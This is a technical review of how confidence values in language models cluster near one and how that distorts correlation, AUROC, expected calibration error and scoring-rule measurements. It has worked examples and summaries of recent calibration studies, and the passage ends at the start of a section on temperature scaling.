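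To test whether models can predict their own answers, they also trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to state, from a GSM8K question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. Where the add-on learned this well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The worst cases were the models that reasoned first and the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style on a single dataset, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

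### Where the two accounts conflict

Both papers give reasons to expect that reinforcement learning will make a model's probabilities diverge from its chances of being correct. They also expect problems where the training text is misleading. Nakkiran and colleagues, for instance, would not expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions, because a model that matches human text will repeat popular mistakes.

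Wagner and Abend treat a question with a few solved examples as a request for a prediction. They argue that the ideal response distribution then puts all the probability on the best answer, even for a base model, which is trained only to imitate text. But when Nakkiran and colleagues prompted base models this way, the models' confidence followed their accuracy instead of moving to one. This held even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT models. Wagner and Abend's argument therefore does not describe how these base models behave.

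Their own framework suggests why. They point out that text matches event probabilities when the writer knows the outcome and reports it faithfully. People who write down the answer to a trivia question have usually looked it up. A model predicting their answer is uncertain mainly because it lacks the fact, so its best estimate of the next words is also its best estimate of the truth, and the first and third targets coincide. The targets differ when the writer is predicting a coin toss, because the writer doesn't know the outcome either.

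The results for base models that reason first are also hard to explain with Wagner and Abend's account. Wagner and Abend expect the probability of the model's best guess to be higher than its chance of being correct, but in these results it was lower. A model that always gave its best answer would not spread 15 of 50 solutions across different wrong answers.

Researchers disagree about what overconfidence means in post-trained models. Wagner and Abend think an overconfident model is behaving as an accurate answerer should, so they would leave its token probabilities alone and improve the probabilities it states in words. Nakkiran and colleagues think pretraining tends to produce calibration and later training can destroy it. The Mistral comparison favors their view that the training loss matters, since the model fine-tuned without DPO also answered questions and remained better calibrated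 than the one trained with DPO.

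## How does clustering near one distort correlations?

Many papers test confidence values by correlating them with correctness, coded as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect answer. The result depends on the spread of the values as well as the information they contain. When values cluster near one, they can correlate negatively with correctness even if they rank answers well. Averaging can also produce a correlation close to one from values that hardly rank the answers at all.

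### A narrow range

Pearson's r, the usual correlation, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A narrow range of values doesn't necessarily lower r, because stretching or shifting a scale leaves it unchanged. For example, if two correct answers have confidence values of 0.99 and two incorrect ones have 0.98, the r between confidence and correctness is exactly 1.

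The correlation does fall when the answers themselves differ little in their chance of being correct, which statisticians call restriction of range. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for perfectly calibrated values. At each level of confidence, the share of correct answers then equals the confidence, so the covariance of confidence and correctness equals the variance of confidence. Dividing by both standard deviations (SD) gives:

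r = SD(confidence) / SD(correctness)

Clustering near one can lower the correlation r between confidence and correctness even when the confidence values are perfectly calibrated. With perfect calibration, r equals the standard deviation of confidence divided by that of correctness (scored 0 or 1). If half of the answers have a confidence of 0.55 and the other half 0.95, these standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.43, so r is 0.46. If the confidence values are 0.90 and 0.98 instead, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.24, and r is only 0.17. AUROC drops less sharply, from 0.77 to 0.68. A low r may therefore mean only that the test had too few hard questions.

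Rounding also matters more when values span a narrow range. The bfloat16 steps of about 0.004 are about 1% of a range of 0.4, but about 20% of a range of 0.02.

Correctness can also vary too little. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports AUROC only for models with at least five correct and five incorrect answers. On one set of questions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors to be included. Even with five errors, each has a fifth of the weight in the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by 0.2.

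### One low value

Eight invented answers show how a single value can reverse a correlation. The last two columns give each answer's squared distance from the mean as a share of the total, on the probability scale and on the log-odds scale.

| Correct? | Confidence | Log-odds | Share of variation, probability | Share of variation, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 3% | 35% |
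| yes | 0.999 | 6.91 | 3% | 9% |
| yes | 0.998 | 6.21 | 3% | 5% |
| yes | 0.99 | 4.60 | 2% | 0% |
| yes | 0.30 | −0.85 | 86% | 42% |
| no | 0.98 | 3.89 | 2% | 0% |
| no | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1% | 3% |
| no | 0.92 | 2.44 | 0% | 6% |

Four of the five correct answers have higher confidence than every incorrect one, yet Pearson's r is about −0.20. The fifth, at 0.30, pulls the mean of the correct answers down to 0.86, below the 0.95 mean of the incorrect ones. A point this far from the rest has high leverage, meaning it can largely determine the result alone. Sampling occasionally produces such points by drawing an unlikely but acceptable word.

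When confidence is converted to log-odds, r is about +0.36. Values of 0.98 and 0.998 are 0.018 apart as probabilities but 2.3 apart in log-odds. The low value still has the most influence, but the value of 0.9999 now has nearly as much. Using log-odds therefore shifts some of the leverage to values near one, where small errors in probability become large differences in log-odds.

AUROC is 0.80 on both scales. The five correct and three incorrect answers form 15 pairs, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them. Log-odds always rise with probability, so converting to them cannot change which member of a pair is higher. The same holds for any change of scale that keeps the values in order. Pearson's r changes because it uses the distances between values. Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, is 0.51 on both scales.

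Two small changes to the example make the difference clearer:

| Answers | Pearson, probability | Pearson, log-odds | Spearman | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 changed to 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 removed | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

An answer at 0.90 is still in last place, so the two rank-based measures stay the same while both Pearson correlations rise.

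Ignoring the distances between scores is useful when their scale is unreliable. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing AUROC over calibration measures. Kim and Kang add another measure based only on order, the average error rate as a system answers more questions, starting with its most confident answers. In the rheumatology results, Microsoft-Decision-1's probabilities for its selected answers were far too high (expected calibration error 0.331), but they still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well (AUROC 0.811).

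### Ties

Rank-based measures cannot separate equal values, which is a different weakness. Token-based scores often tie at exactly one because of rounding or truncation, and rescaling cannot break these ties.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It gives 900 answers the maximum confidence and the other 100, all of them wrong, a lower value. Each correct answer then ranks above 100 of the 300 wrong ones and ties with the other 200 at the maximum. Since ties count as half, AUROC is only 0.67, even though every answer with a lower value is wrong.

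The rule for ties greatly affects AUROC here. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts a pair only if the correct answer has strictly higher confidence. Under that rule, the same answers would have an AUROC of 0.33, which looks worse than chance, and a constant score would have an AUROC of 0. Standard software gives ties half credit, so the numbers a paper reports may not follow the formula it prints.

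Spearman's correlation has a further problem, because correctness takes only two values and is therefore full of ties itself. For a large set of answers with accuracy a and no ties in confidence, the relation to AUROC is approximately:

ρ = 2 × √(3a(1 − a)) × (AUROC − 0.5)

When confidence ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, its Spearman correlation with correctness is 0.87 if half of the answers are correct, but only 0.38 if 95% are. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67 at 50% accuracy and 0.90 at 95%, so rank correlations from benchmarks with different accuracies are not directly comparable.

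### Ceilings in stated confidence

The clearest measurements of ceiling effects come from stated, or verbalized, confidence. Clustering has the same statistical consequences for these values as for token probabilities.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small models 524 trivia questions under greedy decoding and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which Cacioli attributes to the 3% to 13% of ratings below 95. That percentage range fits six of the models, but about 28% of the seventh model's ratings were below 95. AUROC also depends on differences among the higher ratings, such as between 95 and 100, so some of the ranking may come from those.

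Cacioli also tested whether token log-probabilities predict the stated ratings, and reports a mean R² of −0.60, where 1 is perfect prediction and values below zero are worse than always guessing the average rating. The mean is negative because one model's ratings barely varied. R² compares the prediction error with the variance of the ratings, so the low variance gave that model an R² of −4.61. Without it, the mean would be about 0.07, which is still a weak relationship.

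Average confidence ratings can be informative even when the individual ratings are nearly useless. Cacioli averaged the seven models' stated confidence on each question, and these averages had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, their effort and five other qualities from 1 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to estimates of success between 0 and 1, counting low effort as a sign of success. On the harder tasks, the estimates based on confidence were too high for every model, by 0.20 to 0.63 on average. Those based on effort ranged from 0.06 too low to 0.28 too high. Effort was also the best predictor of failure more often than confidence was.

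Ratings of how pleasant a task was had a smaller calibration error than confidence ratings but predicted failure poorly, so less exaggerated ratings are not always more informative. To compare numerical ratings with ratings in words, the researchers measured absolute agreement rather than rank correlation, because so many scores could be tied.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token-based confidence in 30 models on eight classification tasks. Token-based confidence is the probability of the chosen answer among the allowed options. In instruction-tuned models, both scores were often near the top of their scales. In a regression over 363 sets of results, a wider spread of stated scores was associated with a higher correlation between the two scores, but also with a larger distance between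 them. A model that spreads out its ratings can therefore rank its answers more usefully without bringing those ratings any closer to its token probabilities.

### Averages hide the scatter

Researchers often sort answers into bins by confidence, calculate each bin's mean confidence and accuracy, and correlate these averages. The averages leave out the variation within bins, which is usually most of the total variation.

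In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers split into ten bins of 100, mean confidence rises in equal steps from bin to bin, and accuracy rises two points at a time, from 51% to 69%. The ten averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. If every answer has its bin's mean confidence, the correlation across the 1,000 individual answers is 0.12 and AUROC is 0.57. The binned correlation correctly shows that accuracy rises with confidence, but it doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

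Clustering causes a further problem when the bins have equal width, because nearly all the answers then fall in the top one. In this invented case, 97% do:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 970 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.35 | 10 | 30% |

If every occupied bin counts equally, r is 0.99, but three of the four points come from only 30 of the 1,000 answers. If seven answers in the lowest bin were correct instead of three, that change of four answers would lower r to 0.18. The correlation over individual answers is low both before the change (0.11) and after it (0.04). Weighting each bin by its number of answers, or using bins with equal numbers of answers, limits the influence of the rare low values. Neither method restores the scatter that averaging removed.

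Averaging over whole experiments has a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both kinds of confidence within each combination of task, model and prompt, the averages had a correlation of 0.483. Within a combination, the correlation across individual answers was 0.135 on average. Much of the higher figure comes from mixing base models with instruction-tuned models, which tended to have higher values on both measures. The correlation of the averages was 0.261 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models alone.

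Mixing groups can also hide a relationship. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 48.0% to 61.7%. A confidence score based on the probability of the generated text fell from 77.6% to 71.0%, as expected when several good answers share the probability. Pooling the question types lowered AUROC for most of the 15 methods tested. AUROC stays the same when every answer's score is rescaled in the same way, but it changes when one group's scores shift relative to another's.

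### When likelier answers are better

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on probability and correctness. It uses the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum does not cluster at the top as single-token values do. For a 500-token text, it is −0.5 if every token has a probability of 0.999 and −53 if every token has a probability of 0.9.

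They tested eight decoding methods:

- Four methods change the distribution at each position: low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p and a rule that drops tokens below a fixed probability.
- Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most promising ones.
- Best-of-N draws N complete texts and returns the most probable.
- Two versions of power sampling try to draw whole texts in proportion to their probability raised to a power above one. This favors probable texts as a whole, whereas a low temperature favors probable tokens one position at a time.

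The six benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), medicine (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval), with up to 500 questions each. The paper lists 14 models (eight Qwen3, four Qwen2.5 and two Olmo 3), counting base and post-trained versions separately. Its description of the experiment also gives 14, but its summary of contributions gives 12.

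The answer depended on what was being compared:

| Comparison | What differs | Relation between probability and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Across questions | The question | Mostly positive, strongest on MATH500 |
| Within one question | The sampled answer | Centered on zero, except on MATH500 |
| Within one decoding method | A setting, such as the number of beams | Positive about as often as negative |
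| Across decoding methods | The method | No consistent direction |

Across questions, the correlation depended mainly on the benchmark and the kind of model, and hardly on the decoding method. In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B-Base had a nearly perfect binned correlation on MATH500 and smaller positive ones on four other benchmarks. Each bin held the same number of answers, which kept rare low values from having undue weight, but averaging still removed the scatter within bins. Rank correlations over individual answers followed the same pattern but were less extreme. They changed little when the average log-probability per token was used instead of the total, so total length is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

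IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions about its form, was the exception. Base models had negative correlations, often large ones, while post-trained models had small positive ones. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen too few examples of instruction following, or may fail to distinguish likely responses that break the rules from other likely responses. For example, if the instruction is to avoid commas, an ordinary sentence with commas may be more probable than a correct response.

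The correlation across questions also tended to be higher where accuracy was higher (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones). Part of this trend could be a statistical artifact, because when a model gets almost everything wrong, the bins' accuracies are all close to zero and differ mostly by chance.

To compare answers to the same question, the researchers drew 32 responses per question at a temperature of 0.25. The rank correlations spread symmetrically around zero, so the likelier of two answers was worse about as often as it was better. The correlations were somewhat more positive on questions where more of the 32 answers were correct, but they varied widely. The paper states that these correlations cannot exceed √0.5, or 0.71, because correctness has only two values. By the formula given earlier, the limit is about 0.87 when half of the answers are correct, so the stated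 limit makes the observed values look closer to the maximum than they are.

Question difficulty probably explains why the two results differ. A hard question tends to lower both the probability of an answer and its chance of being correct, which creates a correlation across questions. Among answers to the same question, difficulty is constant, and differences in probability may come mostly from wording. This would also explain why weighting votes by probability often did worse than a plain majority vote in these experiments, since the weights can help only if the better answers to a given question are more probable.

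Changing a decoder's settings usually produced more probable text, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Zenn and Geiping then compared sampling at a temperature of 0.25 with each other method at its most accurate setting. None of the other methods was reliably better across benchmarks, even though the comparison favored them, since in practice nobody knows the best setting beforehand. Power sampling consistently found more probable texts, but they were not always more accurate. Some token-by-token methods produced less probable texts that were more often correct.

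Fine-tuning base models on their own high-probability outputs produced the same split. Training on power samples often helped on MATH500, where probability and correctness were positively correlated, and had mixed effects elsewhere. All the models had at most about eight billion parameters, and outputs were capped at 3,072 tokens. The main experiments left out Qwen3's thinking mode because it often reached that limit before giving an answer, so they provide little evidence about long reasoning traces.

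### Confidence and the difficulty of a problem

If difficulty drives the correlation across questions, a model's confidence values should also predict which problems other models fail. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems, E2H-AMC and HARP. For each model, it defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong.

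They compared the average entropy of a solution's tokens with three other signals. One was how often a model's answers disagreed when the same problem was reworded in seven ways. Another was semantic entropy, which measures how widely seven sampled answers differ in meaning, and the last was the length of the solution. These are the average Spearman correlations with difficulty, where the last two columns combine both sets:

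| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Solved problems only | Failed problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement under rewording | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

Token entropy was by far the weakest signal over all problems. Averaging is a likely cause, because the mean covers every token of the solution, including formatting and routine algebra, where entropy is near zero whatever the problem. Ties are a less likely cause, because the two signals based on repeated answers can take only a limited number of values, so they produce ties, and they still did better. Converting entropy to another scale could not have helped, because these are rank correlations.

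Among problems the model failed, all four correlations were low, and token entropy's was no longer clearly lower than the other three. Restricted range may partly explain this. The other models often fail the same problems, so difficulty varies less within this group.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the results for rewording and semantic entropy come from four models per set and those for the other two measures come from eight. But token entropy was also less consistent in a further test of three models on reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge. Disagreement under rewording correlated positively with difficulty in all nine combinations of model and task, from 0.24 to 0.48, while the correlation for token entropy changed sign in several of the reading and deduction results.

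## How does clustering near one distort calibration measurements?

Expected calibration error (ECE), the most widely used measure of calibration, compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers that have similar confidence. When nearly all the values are close to one, most answers fall into the same group, where overconfidence in some answers cancels out underconfidence in others. A model can then have an ECE of zero even if its more confident answers are wrong more often.

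### How ECE works

To calculate ECE, a researcher divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, usually 10, 15 or 20 of equal width, and sorts the answers into them by confidence. Each bin has a gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine predictions and five bins, two of which are empty:

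| Bin | Confidence values | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63 (wrong), 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 (wrong) | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

Weighting each bin's gap by its number of answers (2, 4 and 3) gives an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same nine predictions have an ECE of 0.176, or 0.236 if the software puts 0.70, which lies on a bin boundary, in the upper bin. Splitting bins in two never lowers ECE, because gaps that canceled out in the larger bin now count separately.

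A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence instead of its midpoint. Midpoints can hide overconfidence when values cluster near one. If the values in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 average 0.998 and 95% of the answers are correct, a point at the midpoint of 0.95 would lie exactly on the diagonal.

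### When every answer is in the top bin

If every value is above 0.9, nine of the ten bins are empty and the formula has only one term left:

ECE = |mean confidence − overall accuracy|

Only the average of the values matters then. Lane lists the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy as a separate measure and calls it crude, because it can be zero when overconfidence in one part of the scale cancels out underconfidence in another.

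Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.92 and the other half 0.99. The answers at 0.92 are right 99% of the time, and those at 0.99 are right 92% of the time. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.955, so ECE is 0. If each half has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.07 in both bins, so ECE is 0.07. A system that sends answers with confidence below 0.95 to a human reviewer would send the half with a 1% error rate and let through the half with an 8% error rate.

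With 15 equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates the two values, and ECE is again 0.07. Two researchers following common practice could therefore report ECEs of 0 and 0.07 for the same answers.

The problem is older than large language models. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Nearly 92% of its confidence values fell in the highest of ten bins, so the other nine bins together made up only about 8% of the weight in the calibration measurement.

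Müller and colleagues argue that ECE is misleading after polarization, the collapse of nearly all probability onto one option that they found in many instruction-tuned models. Once the confidence values are nearly constant, ECE mostly reflects the model's accuracy, and it can be "deceptively low" if that accuracy happens to match the confidence. For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.98, those values don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet its ECE is 0.01 on a test where it gets 97% right and 0.38 on one where it gets 60% right.

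This describes what can happen more than what they found, since instruction tuning raised ECE in most of the model families they tested. But it does affect how to interpret their finding that ECE was much higher on reasoning-heavy questions than on factual ones. They conclude that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about facts but become unreliable for reasoning. A polarized model would show the same pattern just because it gets more of the harder questions wrong.

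Müller and colleagues therefore publish reliability diagrams alongside ECE and mark the number of answers in each bin. The counts make it obvious when most answers share a bin. A ten-bin diagram still would not reveal the reversal in the example above, though, because it would show a single point on the diagonal.

### Changing the bins

The simplest fix is to put the same number of answers in every bin, which makes the bins narrow where the values are crowded. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), using simulated data modeled on the outputs of ten image classifiers. They had set the true calibration error, so they could measure how far each estimate was from it on average. Equal-count bins gave closer estimates than equal-width bins for every binned measure they tried, and the advantage was larger where the confidence values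 were more skewed toward one.

Equal-count bins cannot meaningfully separate answers with the same confidence. If 60% of the values are exactly 1, six of ten bins contain only ones and are no more informative than a single bin. Ties below one can also make a calibrated model appear miscalibrated. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a confidence of 0.95 and 950 of them are correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Splitting them at random into ten bins gives an ECE of roughly 0.017, because some bins get more of the 50 wrong answers than others. If the software leaves tied answers in their original order and all the wrong answers are among the last 100 questions, ECE is 0.09.

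Some scores produce ties by design. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's certainty about a claim from the total probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". The score is usually the difference between the two totals, but it is exactly 1 whenever the two most likely tokens represent the same verdict. If "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.25, and "False" and "false" 0.20 each, the score is 1, although the totals differ by only 0.2.

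Stated confidence has many ties too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model's three favorite numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. They then recalculated ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, changing only the bins:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 |
| 10 of equal count | 0.051 |

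The paper says ECE changes by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but the values in its table differ by 24%. Switching between equal-width and equal-count bins changed ECE by more than either figure. The paper's main comparison, between rating scales, was less sensitive to the number of bins. A scale from 0 to 20 had a lower ECE than the usual 0 to 100 scale with 10, 15 and 20 bins.

When a model uses only a few confidence values, a researcher can report the accuracy at each value instead of binning them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, gave a rating of 100 to 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were correct. That one rating accounts for most of the model's ECE of 0.15.

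Roelofs and colleagues also proposed ECESweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with one bin and keeps adding more, each holding an equal number of predictions, as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin. It then calculates the calibration error with the last number of bins before a drop appeared. They reason that accuracy should rise with confidence in any sensible model, so a drop is probably due to chance.

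This assumption makes ECESweep unsuitable for finding reversals. In the example with 0.92 and 0.99, accuracy drops from 0.99 in the first bin to 0.92 in the second, so ECESweep goes back to one bin and returns 0. The simulations could not have exposed this weakness because all their calibration curves were constructed to rise with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues base their assumption on models trained to maximize the likelihood of the correct label. A language model's token probabilities are not trained to predict whether a whole answer is correct, and in Pathak and colleagues' tests, incorrect reasoning traces often had higher average confidence than correct ones.

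Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used ECESweep for all their calibration measurements on 30 open language models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. A low ECESweep value is more convincing alongside a check that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones. AUROC would be enough for this check, since it is about 0.30 in the reversed example, well below chance.

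### Measures without bins

Smooth estimators replace the bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.95, they use all the answers but give more weight to those with confidence near 0.95. A small change in one answer's confidence then changes the estimate only slightly, whereas with bins it can move the answer across a boundary and make ECE jump.

The researcher still has to choose the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a statistics paper, draws a smoothed reliability diagram with a bandwidth of 0.1 and finds that it mostly agrees with the binned one. That bandwidth would be far too wide for values clustered near one. With bell-curve weights, an answer at 0.99 would have 78% as much influence on the estimate at 0.92 as an answer at 0.92. The estimated accuracies in the reversed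 example would be about 0.96 and 0.95 instead of 0.99 and 0.92. A bandwidth of 0.01 would separate the two groups almost completely.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths on the log-odds scale instead, where values near one lie farther apart. The user still has to choose the smoothing width, and halving it requires twice as many answers to keep the paper's bound on the estimation error the same. Values of exactly one are still a problem because their log-odds are infinite.

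Smoothing also doesn't show whether the confidence values are informative. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes this criticism of SmoothECE, a smooth version of ECE. SmoothECE's diagrams made it hard to choose between two methods of correcting image classifiers.

Scoring rules need neither bins nor bandwidths because they score each answer separately. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The logarithmic score is −ln c for a correct answer with confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for an incorrect one. Lower is better for both, and both are lowest on average when confidence equals the true chance of being correct.

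The table compares the reversed values with two alternatives for the same answers, assuming a sample large enough for chance to play no part:

| Measure | Reversed (0.92 and 0.99) | 0.955 for every answer | True accuracy of each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, two equal-count bins | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| ECESweep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
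| Logarithmic score | 0.243 | 0.184 | 0.167 |

Both scoring rules rank the informative values ahead of the constant, which doesn't distinguish between answers, and rank the reversed values last. None of the ECE measures ranks the informative values ahead of the constant.

Brier scores differ little because most of each score comes from the overall error rate. Lane splits the score into three parts: reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.07², or 0.0049. Resolution measures how well the confidence values separate groups with different accuracies, here 0.0012, and is subtracted. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, here 0.955 × 0.045, or 0.0430. The score is therefore 0.0049 − 0.0012 + 0.0430, or 0.0467. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would do slightly better, at 0.045, even though 0.047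 looks excellent in isolation.

The logarithmic score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to confidence errors near one. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.999 to answers that are right 99% of the time, its Brier score is less than 1% worse than it would be with a confidence of 0.99, while its logarithmic score is about 25% worse.

Because of this sensitivity, one value rounded to 1 can make the score of a whole test infinite, since a wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite penalty. Capping the values prevents this, but the result then depends on the cap. The penalty for a wrong answer at the cap is 16 if the cap is 1 − 10⁻⁷ and 35 if it is 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Lane warns that incorrect answer keys can also have a large effect. If 1% of the keys are wrong and the model gives the true answer to those questions with a confidence of 0.9999, those questions add 0.09 to its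 average score.

None of these measures can distinguish between groups of answers that have the same confidence but different accuracy. Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.6 but is right every time on half of the cases and 20% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated by any test that uses only confidence and correctness. In their image classifier, the top bin was off by about 0.01 overall but by about 0.05 when the model predicted one particular class. Finding these errors requires calculating accuracy separately for each class or, with a language model, for each subject or type of question.

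### How many answers are needed near one

Even a good calibration measure is imprecise on a small test set. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) calculated ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions with 11 equal-count bins. The base model's ECE was 0.097, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 0.126. Training the model to agree with wrong answers raised ECE to 0.103, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. With about 91 answers per bin and a model accuracy of 56%, chance alone typically moves a bin's accuracy by about five percentage points.

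Chance also biases ECE upward in well-calibrated models. The formula takes absolute values, so random gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of canceling. Roelofs and colleagues measured substantial errors with ordinary ECE in samples of 200 answers from a simulated, perfectly calibrated model. In another simulation, detecting a true error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

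The confidence values in that second simulation were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its numbers don't transfer directly to clustered values. Accuracy varies less by chance when it is close to one. The difference between 0.99 and 0.97 accuracy is therefore clear among 500 answers with 0.99 confidence, where a calibrated model would make about five errors and a model with 0.97 accuracy would make about 15.

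The difficulty near one is that much smaller gaps matter. Accuracies of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, which barely changes ECE, but the first means ten times as many errors. To find out how much data a claim of 0.999 requires, suppose a model makes no errors in n independent answers. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

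(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is about −e when e is small. After 100 answers without an error, the true error rate could still be 3%. Supporting a claim of 0.999 takes about 3,000 answers without an error, and a single error raises the requirement considerably:

| Accuracy claimed | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
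|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 470 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A model can fail this test even if its confidence values are correct. If its true accuracy is 0.999, it will make an average of three errors in 3,000 answers and has only a 5% chance of making none. Passing the test shows that accuracy is at least 0.999, but a model usually has to be more accurate than that to pass.

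Only answers at the confidence level in question count toward the required number. If a tenth of a model's answers have values around 0.999, a test needs about 30,000 questions to collect 3,000 of them. Sampling more answers to each question helps less than adding questions. Sixteen solutions to each of 200 problems make 3,200 answers, but if the model misinterprets a problem, most of its 16 solutions will often be wrong, so these answers provide much less evidence than answers to 3,200 separate questions would.

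## Can clustered values be corrected by rescaling?

Rescaling can often bring values clustered near one down to a model's actual accuracy, but it can't separate answers that have the same value. If a right answer and a wrong one both have a confidence of 0.999, any formula that uses only that number gives both the same new value. How useful rescaling is therefore depends on whether small differences near one still indicate which answers are more likely to be correct, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

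### Fitting and testing a correction

The standard corrections require labeled answers, which a person or a program has marked as correct or incorrect. The researcher sets some of these aside for testing and uses the rest to fit a function that turns each recorded value into a new one, usually by minimizing the average logarithmic score. The researcher then applies the fitted function unchanged to the test answers and checks whether the new values match the accuracy there. Testing on the fitting data would favor flexible functions, which can fit chance patterns in the labels.

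Wang (2023), in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*, calls these methods post-hoc because they are applied after training and leave the model unchanged. A correction can change which answers a program sends to a human reviewer, but it doesn't make any answer more accurate.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling recalculates the probabilities at a single fitted temperature, T. With two possible answers, this is the same as dividing the log-odds by T. These are the results for T = 3.3:

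| Raw probability | Log-odds | Log-odds divided by 3.3 | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
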